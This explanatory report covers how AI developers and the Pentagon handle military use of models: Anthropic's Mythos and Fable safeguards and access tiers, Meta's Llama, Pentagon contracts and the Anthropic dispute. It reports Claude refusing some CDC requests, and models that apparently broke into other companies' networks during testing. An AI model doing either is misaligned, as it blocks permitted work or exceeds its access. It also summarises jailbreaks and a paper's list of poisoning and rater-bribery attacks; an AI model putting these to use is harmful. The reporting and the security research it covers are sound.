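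Anthropic has tried a milder approach with computer security. Quartz (2026) reports that the company chose not to train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, specifically for cyber tasks, but the model's cyber skills improved anyway. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributes this to gains in general capability. In the company's tests, Opus 5 found security flaws 79.4% of the time, nearly matching the 80% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time. But Opus 5 turned flaws into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

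The gap in exploits suggests that training choices matter where an attacker's work differs from a maintainer's. Opus 5 is a cheaper model, which may explain part of the gap, although Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes its general intelligence as close to that of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, provides some further support. Anthropic experimented with limiting its cyber skills during training. The model ended up with cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6 and better abilities overall, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. So a developer may be able to slow the growth of a military skill for a while, though the ability to find flaws is much harder to limit than the ability to exploit them.

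Removing militarily useful capabilities therefore does much less damage to a specialised biology model than to a general agent. Evo 2 still does nearly everything most of its users want without human viruses, while a general agent that could not plan, analyse or write code would have almost no customers. Most armed forces are also not seeking the knowledge that is easiest to remove, since nearly all states have renounced biological weapons.

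Developers can also leave a dangerous capability in a model and block access to it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. The capability is still in the model, despite the article's title. Separate software passes any cyber request it detects to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, Anthropic reports. The company released the same model, without some of these safeguards, as Mythos 5.

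## Deciding who may use a model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so what customers can do depends largely on which version Anthropic lets them use. Access rules like this try to keep a model's uses apart by limiting who can use it. A developer can enforce them only if it knows who its customers are and can cut them off, which depends on how it releases the model.

### Four ways to release a model

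| Arrangement | Who the developer can exclude | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights: anyone may download the model | Nobody in practice, though a licence can forbid some users | The user publishes the work, or someone informs |
| Open commercial service: anyone may subscribe | Customers it catches breaking the rules, and countries it does not serve | Software scans requests, and staff study stored records |
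| Vetted customers: users must prove who they are | Anyone who fails the checks | The same records, with a known name attached |
| Closed circle: the developer invites partners | Everyone it has not invited | The same records, from far fewer customers |

In the last three arrangements the model stays on computers run by the developer or its cloud partners, so the developer can monitor what customers ask for. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, or ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. Before the launch, testers attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. Anthropic still expects that someone will eventually find one, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A service open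 to the public can make misuse slow and risky, but it cannot guarantee that a hostile agency posing as an ordinary customer will get nothing from it.

Vetting lets a developer ask much more of users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes the cyber safeguards for approved security professionals at three levels. Individuals must show government photo ID and can get only the lowest level. The second is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, and it covers up to 75 people in each organisation. The third covers up to 25 and allows tests on systems such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic reviews applications for the third level with the US government. Members must normally let the company keep their data, although some organisations are exempt.

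Government teams can also apply for the second level. They must confirm that someone with authority over the target system has approved each test in advance. In principle, this separates defence from espionage, because no foreign ministry will approve a spy agency's break-in to its own systems.

**Example – One team, two networks**

A government security team gets approval to test the tax office's network, and the tax office consents. The team gives the model some of the tax office's code and asks it to find flaws that an intruder could exploit.

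The next month the team obtains code that a foreign ministry uses and asks the same question. The ministry has not consented, so the team is breaking the programme's rules. But the two requests may look identical to Anthropic's monitoring software, which cannot determine from the code whose network the team means to enter.

### The closed circle around Mythos

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. When it announced the model in April 2026, it also launched Project Glasswing, a programme in which partners including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic described the programme's purpose as defensive, but in the same announcement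 it said that it had been discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials, and that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

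People outside the approved group apparently gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the announcement, citing documents and one unnamed person. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. The group had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

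It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the intruders before a journalist asked about them. David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. Lindner also took it for granted that China had got in. That is a guess, but a state intelligence service has far better means than an online forum.

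### Which agencies had Mythos

Almost everything known about how American agencies used Mythos comes from anonymous sources. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two of them as saying that the NSA was using the model. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which was then trying to cut Anthropic off as a supplier. Two days later, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends government networks, did not have access. Mythos, which Anthropic had released for defensive work, thus reached a military intelligence agency before it reached the main civilian defender.

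The Financial Times report in early June about Anthropic engineers at the NSA also said that the agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, and other technology writers repeated the claim, though the details are less definite than the headlines. According to TechSpot, one person close to the arrangement told the newspaper that the model would be useful for getting into foreign networks, but it was unclear whether the agency was using it in live campaigns. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* names China and Iran as possible targets and adds that it is not known whether the engineers take part in active operations.

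"Offensive cyber operations" can also mean preparation, such as finding flaws in foreign software and building exploits for later use. The reporting, which relies on unnamed sources, indicates offensive work of some kind, but it does not show that anyone has used Mythos to break into a foreign network.

The same agencies used the model defensively as well. The tests on classified American systems ran through Project Glasswing, the unnamed official told Finley.

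### The order to keep foreigners out

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, saying it had no other way to be sure of complying. A service with hundreds of millions of users presumably cannot verify every user's nationality in an evening.

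The officials gave no details in writing. Anthropic understood that they were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The security experts who wrote to the government in protest also thought it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly.

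An order aimed at foreigners then also cut off American intelligence staff from the model. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two unnamed people who said parts of the NSA had lost Mythos 5, although one of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The Economist's defence editor, citing a US official, wrote that the agency's red teams, which test its networks by attacking them, had lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing.

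Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which the company described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration. Fable 5 returned around the end of June.

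On 6 July Satter reported for Reuters that CISA, which did not have Mythos in April, was using it to look for flaws in government software. *Exclusive-US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* cites three unnamed people, two of whom said the audits had already found many flaws. Reuters could not establish how serious the flaws were or how much code the agency had checked.

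### What the rules separated

Between April and July, access rules determined which institutions had one of the world's best cyber tools. CISA gained access, NSA analysts lost at least the newest version, and foreign companies that relied on Fable 5 went without it for more than two weeks. These events contradict the claim that a capable model will reach whoever wants it.

The rules did much less to separate defensive from offensive use. If the Financial Times was right, the NSA, which was preparing attacks, and a programme for repairing software used the same model at the same time. Anthropic only had to give the agency access and send some engineers, without building a weapon for it.

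The government also gained a say in who has access. In April Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself. By late June it needed the Commerce Department's permission to let them back in, and since October it has been moving them into the third level of its verification programme, where the government takes part in reviewing applications. A state may therefore come to help write access rules that a developer first set to limit it.

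### Open weights and the Llama case

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all control over who uses it. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how this can benefit a military. Armed forces can run an open model on their own secure computers, retrain it on classified material and change contractors without asking the developer. CSIS compares the weights to the technical data needed to maintain an aircraft. The US Army valued such data so highly that it rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winning one because the bidder offered too little access to it. Armies that the developer dislikes can use the published weights in the same ways.

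Meta published the weights of its Llama models under terms that forbade military use and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early version of Llama to build a military tool called ChatBIT. They retrained the model on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer questions and help process intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not switch the model off. Outsiders learned of the project because the researchers had described it in a paper.

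The military value of ChatBIT was probably small. It used a model with 13 billion weights that was already out of date, and a Meta research executive doubted that so little extra data could achieve much. Reuters did not show that Chinese forces had put it into service. But the case shows that a licence cannot stop an army from using a model once it has the file.

Days later Meta opened Llama to American defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. In 2025 it extended the permission to NATO and several European and Asian allies. The earlier ban had restrained American contractors that complied with it, but not the Chinese researchers who were already using Llama for military work without permission.

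Meta's terms matter less to the Chinese army now because the strongest open models come from Chinese developers and Chinese forces buy domestic models. The gap between open and closed models has also narrowed, and AISI estimates that open models trail by only a few months in cyber skills.

### How much access rules are worth

Even a short delay can help defenders. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Flaws that its partners repair before then will stay repaired, so defenders can keep the benefit of their lead after it ends. They have to be quick, though, because the slow part is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws, and most of that work falls on people outside Anthropic. An attacker's lead is less lasting, because a stock of secret exploits loses value as rivals with similar models find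 and fix the same flaws.

Access rules also let the developer see some of what users are doing. Anthropic can study suspicious requests and withdraw a customer's access, whereas Meta could do neither with ChatBIT. This advantage is smaller for military users. Some approved organisations can have Anthropic keep none of their data, and the public knows about the NSA's work only because people talked to reporters.

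The rules had their clearest effect on who may use a model, but the purpose argument is also weakest there. Meta's revised terms allowed American and allied forces to use its models, while the Chinese army remained unauthorised. The June order excluded foreigners, and Anthropic presents American and allied leadership in AI as a security goal. All three examples give good support to the view that access rules only determine which military benefits.

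That view is more accurate for the great powers than for others. China has its own developers, so keeping an American model closed delays it by months at most. A small state or a criminal group has to wait until someone publishes comparable weights, and by then defenders may have fixed many of the vulnerabilities.

A civilian programme would need to keep its model's weights and refuse access to all armed forces, and neither company tried doing both. Meta initially planned to bar all militaries but released its weights, while Anthropic kept its weights but let the NSA use its model. A programme that did both could probably deny its model to foreign militaries for a while, if it could also stop them from stealing it. It is much less certain that the programme could refuse its own government, since a single letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make Fable 5 unavailable worldwide.

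## How the Pentagon buys commercial AI models

The US government can usually buy an AI company's model for its armed forces instead of forcing the company to supply it. In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The four companies were to develop agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Pentagon did not say which missions the agents would support.

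This was a large step up from late 2024, when, according to Fortune (2024), the military's work with generative AI still seemed to be mostly small projects and tests. OpenAI had lifted its ban on military use only that year.

### How a purchase works

Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that American agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software. The government buys a product already on the market and accepts commercial terms, which can include the supplier's usage restrictions.

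The Pentagon has recently favoured "other transaction" agreements, which free both sides from many procurement rules and suit companies that have never sold to the armed forces. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) found, through a survey and interviews, that decision-makers at AI companies liked the Pentagon as a customer despite its usual contracts. They wanted quick awards and negotiable terms, and disliked fixed requirements.

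Looser rules also make favouritism easier. One expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that these agreements are a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion in one fiscal year for nine AI companies the magazine examined.

### What the four companies agreed to do

The public knew little about the 2025 agreements until The Intercept sued for them under freedom-of-information law. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decisions.

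The companies were to supply advice as well as software. The Pentagon could give them:

- test data based on its own uses of AI
- briefings on its missions and the threats it faces
- its plans for adopting AI in future.

In return, the companies would brief officials on how well their models performed and what later models might do. They would comment on the department's AI strategy, take part in crisis simulations and forecast the risks of their own products. Google would also report on how adversaries use AI.

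All four contracts share an aim that bears on whether military use can be kept from influencing the development of general-purpose models. The Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" (the most advanced ones) in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This could mean adapting a separate copy for the armed forces, or using what a company learns from military users to improve the next model it sells to everyone. The contracts seem to allow both, since the Pentagon intended its briefings to inform the "development / release of technologies".

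Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the papers cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. The close cooperation shows that the companies were doing much more than selling a finished product, though it does not prove that the limits are meaningless.

### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The order is a strategy memorandum of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It rests on the view that private companies make the best models and that the military should adopt them as fast as it can. Hegseth set several deadlines:

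| Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Choose at least three AI projects in each service, command and agency, to follow seven leading projects | 30 days |
| Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | 90 days |
| Put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services | 180 days |
| Show a first version of each leading project to users | Six months |
| Deploy suppliers' latest models | Within 30 days of each public release |

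Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A company that wanted stricter limits could then refuse to sell its models but could not impose those limits as a condition of sale.

The 30-day rule leaves little time for testing. Hegseth accepted this, writing that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can also waive any requirement not set by statute. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on procurement law, warns that officials are gaining wider powers to waive rules while the department loses the experienced staff who would know when a waiver is safe.

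Two of the seven leading projects, GenAI.mil and a scheme for office agents, are for everyday work, and the other five are for fighting and intelligence. One of the five, Agent Network, is meant to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth also promised that the armed forces would use the computing platform of the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's science programme. He did so within about two months of the platform's launch.

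The Pentagon did not immediately publish its standard any-lawful-use clause, as a law-firm note on LexBlog pointed out. But long before the 180 days ran out in July, officials were demanding in negotiations that companies accept the principle. The most visible case was Anthropic, which refused to drop its bans on two uses and later went to court. Hegseth also demanded that models be free of ideological "tuning", and contract language on that did not come until 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that contracting staff received template clauses they can adapt to each purchase.

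### A chatbot for three million staff

GenAI.mil, the most visible of the seven projects, was already running when Hegseth wrote. The department opened the portal on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that staff found a pop-up on their screens reading "I want YOU to use AI", and that some had never heard of the project.

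Use of the GenAI.mil portal grew quickly. Early reactions were mixed, but by April the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force had all made it their preferred system (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August, it had 1.7 million users out of about three million staff. A few weeks later, a senior official said more than two million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

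Military versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August. Staff may use them for sensitive but unclassified information, and OpenAI does not train its models on what they enter. The expected work is ordinary, including planning, policy, logistics and filling in travel forms (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

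ChatGPT took much longer to arrive than Hegseth's timetable would suggest. The department announced it in February, in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and months of security testing followed, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The 30-day rule applies to new versions of a model, and later updates may go faster now that OpenAI has passed the tests once.

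Officials disagree about how useful the GenAI.mil portal is. In June the Department of War (2026) announced that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents and cut many tasks from months to days. Anonymous officials gave more mixed accounts in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). One would not look at staff work until its author had run it through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This official complained that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox and offered no way to build agents.

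That last complaint is hard to reconcile with the department's hundreds of thousands of agents, unless some offices have tools that others lack. The twelvefold difference is only one person's estimate, but it suggests that a commercial model can lose much of its value under military security rules. The department's user counts don't measure whether the work got better.

### Models on classified networks

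Models used for secret work have to run on the military's classified networks, and Anthropic's were the first to do so. In May 2026, after its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies, according to the German broadcaster DW: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now runs Grok. Oracle became the eighth, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

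By 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. That included all the work on the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform that the military licenses from Palantir. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models, and found Grok faster than both.

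Michael had publicly defended the break with Anthropic, so this comparison is hardly neutral. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement.

### What OpenAI's contract allows

OpenAI reached its own classified agreement on 27 February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company published the next day, lists three "red lines". The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

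The contract clauses in the same statement are looser than the red lines. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". They bar it from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the restriction doesn't cover weapons that have no such requirement. The original text also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, again by reference to existing law.

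OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published text supports this only in part. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control has no date. As practical safeguards, OpenAI also supplies the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself.

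OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon drew heavy criticism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause that the system must not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second clause records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, including with commercially purchased personal data.

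OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The two new clauses do not mention this.

Critics have focused on the qualifying words. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asks how a ban on "intentional" surveillance applies to Americans whose records turn up by chance in large datasets. The EFF, a digital-rights group, objects to the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", because in the group's view the government has long read those laws as permitting mass surveillance and has fought to keep courts from deciding whether they do.

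**Example – The phones near a port**

A military unit following a foreign smuggler could buy location data for every phone near an American port and ask the model which ones were often close to the smuggler's. The model might list forty phones, most of them belonging to dock workers who are US citizens.

The unit can argue that it set out to follow a foreigner and did not deliberately track any American. A critic can reply that the unit knew it would find Americans' phones. The published clauses do not settle the question.

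The Intercept obtained an amended OpenAI contract, also dated 27 February. Under the contract, OpenAI engineers will work inside the military and may go to the combatant commands, which run operations. The government redacted the entire section headed "System Oversight".

The terms that Google and xAI accepted are harder to establish, because the government has yet to hand over the contracts for their classified work. The papers released so far on the two companies contain no oversight section. The Pentagon's announcement of the May agreements refers to "lawful operational use", and The Decoder presumes that the other companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI. The Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) reports that one of the contractors said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

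In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls this way of governing AI "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate. A contract binds only those who sign it, and outsiders can read only the parts of these contracts that a company publishes or a lawsuit brings out.

### The security case against commercial models

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that military systems may need protection from commercial AI, whereas most arguments for separation are about keeping civilian AI out of military hands.

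They start from traceability, the practice of documenting everything that goes into a system so that engineers can show nobody has tampered with it. Military and safety-critical systems normally have to meet this standard. Commercial models do not, because developers train them on vast amounts of text from the web and on feedback from workers whom the military cannot trace. An enemy could exploit this in several ways:

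- by planting malicious examples on web pages that developers are likely to collect
- by bribing or posing as one of the people who prepare data or rate a model's answers
- by jailbreaking the model
- by questioning the public version to learn about the military version built on it.

Khlaaf and colleagues also worry about personal data. A model trained on people's posts and records may help anyone who uses it, including an enemy, find and target those people. They therefore want governments to consider building models for military use only, without commercial components. They acknowledge that such models would still make mistakes and could still leak their training data through their answers.

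The evidence for these attacks comes from research demonstrations rather than known attacks on armed forces, so it is unclear how easily an enemy could carry one out. The paper's assessment of what general-purpose models can do is also now too low. But the security argument does not depend on the models being weak, and a more capable model would do more damage if an enemy had tampered with it.

Since 2024 the Pentagon has put commercial models on its classified networks. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required a department-wide policy on AI security that covers the whole life of a system, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. Meanwhile, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons systems. It also questions whether the Pentagon can get the data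 it needs to check proprietary systems.

Toh and Mullins attribute the difficulty to the military paying for access to AI models that companies own, which limits how far it can inspect or control them. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise, especially in managing data, while still buying some commercial technology.

Michael wants to avoid dependence on one company by using several. This helps if a supplier withdraws or falls behind, but it protects less against poisoned data, because rival developers collect much of the same data from the web. Khlaaf and colleagues also cite research in which attacks on one model worked on others.

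In 2026 Khlaaf also told The Intercept that the plan to have AI companies forecast the risks of their own products for the Pentagon was a conflict of interest. Khlaaf pointed to recent disclosures that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' networks during testing.

### Civilian first, military afterwards

The Pentagon did not commission ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. As Bowne notes, industry pays for most AI development and aims it at civilian uses, whereas governments funded earlier military technologies to meet security needs. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, the 30 days begin only when a model is released to the public, so public release is expected to come first. The models began with separation of direction, but this did not keep them out of the armed forces, because the Pentagon wanted the general abilities that companies had built for civilian users.

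Military influence comes later, when the model is adapted. *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), a Lieber Institute post, argues that a buyer's requirements can shape how suppliers design a capability from the start. Those requirements may also affect civilian customers. The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and its contract terms can become rules for the whole industry, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). For instance, a company that must satisfy the Pentagon that its model is politically neutral may find it cheaper to change the model for everyone than to maintain two versions.

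This influence is probably modest for now, because $200 million is small compared with what the largest AI companies earn from civilian customers. A civilian AGI programme could probably sell to the armed forces for some years and still choose its own goals. Choosing its own goals would be harder if it also accepted military test data and mission briefings, as the four companies did, because its researchers would then know where the model fell short for military users and could easily start working on those weaknesses.

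## What happened when a supplier refused some military uses

In July 2025 Anthropic made the same kind of agreement with the Pentagon as Google, OpenAI and xAI. Seven months later it refused the clause allowing any lawful use, and the government tried to shut it out of all federal work. The dispute is the best test so far of whether a supplier can sell a model to armed forces and still prevent its use for particular military tasks.

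### Two limits on a military model

Judge Rita Lin, who decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work.

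Anthropic's rules for these users were already loose. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always ruled out two uses:

- mass surveillance of Americans
- lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself could pick out a target, decide that it meets the conditions for attack and launch the strike.

Anthropic wanted to keep the military from using Claude for two tasks, but accepted nearly all other military uses.

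Officials did not treat the limits as a danger at first. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months while the limits were in force, then cleared it for Top Secret work. The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, and Anthropic gave up most but kept these two. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract wording by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

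### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government does not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", none of which would ever hold a veto over it.

He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

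Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own classified agreement the same day.

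Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contracts.

Civilian agencies had already started to cut off Claude. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Federal Housing Finance Agency had all done so.

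### The case for the government

The government's main argument is that an unelected company should not be able to stop an operation the law allows, because Congress makes the law and voters choose the president who commands the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the argument more moderately than Trump or Hegseth did. Thayer writes that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

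The best evidence for this argument came from Anthropic. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could ask for an exception to one of the limits by calling Anthropic in real time. The offer may have been meant to make the limit more flexible, but it would also have put a company executive on the phone during an operation. Commanders can plan around a fixed limit much more easily than around a call whose outcome they can't predict. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other part in operational decisions.

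The second argument is that a supplier's ability to change its model is itself a risk. In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model the Pentagon was already running. But the Pentagon also needs new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train each one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeal judges' reply that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

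Two incidents made the worry more concrete. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Michael took the questions as a sign that the software might stop working when troops needed it. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

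The two incidents show that a customer may not know in advance what a model will refuse, which matters far more to a military headquarters than to an office. Neither incident shows that Anthropic would sabotage a model.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. On autonomous warfare, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake could do. Any manufacturer might give this sort of warning about its product without claiming a veto over autonomous warfare itself.

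However, if models become reliable enough to choose targets, a company that objected only to their unreliability will no longer have a reason to refuse.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance would apply even if Claude did the job well. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Older privacy rules worked partly because no agency had enough staff to read everything it was allowed to collect. With a model, an agency no longer needs that staff, even if the law stays the same. If Amodei is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully gives the least protection where Anthropic thinks the law is out of date.

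The government can reply that Congress, not a company, should update the law. That is a strong reply to a supplier that wants to stop the state from doing something altogether, but a weaker one to a supplier that only declines to take part. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude if it preferred another supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued in court that the government could choose not to buy a model that failed to meet its needs.

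Both sides in the lawsuits agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. The dispute was over whether it could also label Anthropic a security risk.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The laws are similar, but the differences in how they define "supply chain risk" mattered a great deal.

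| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Judge Lin, in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won 2–1 on 25 September |

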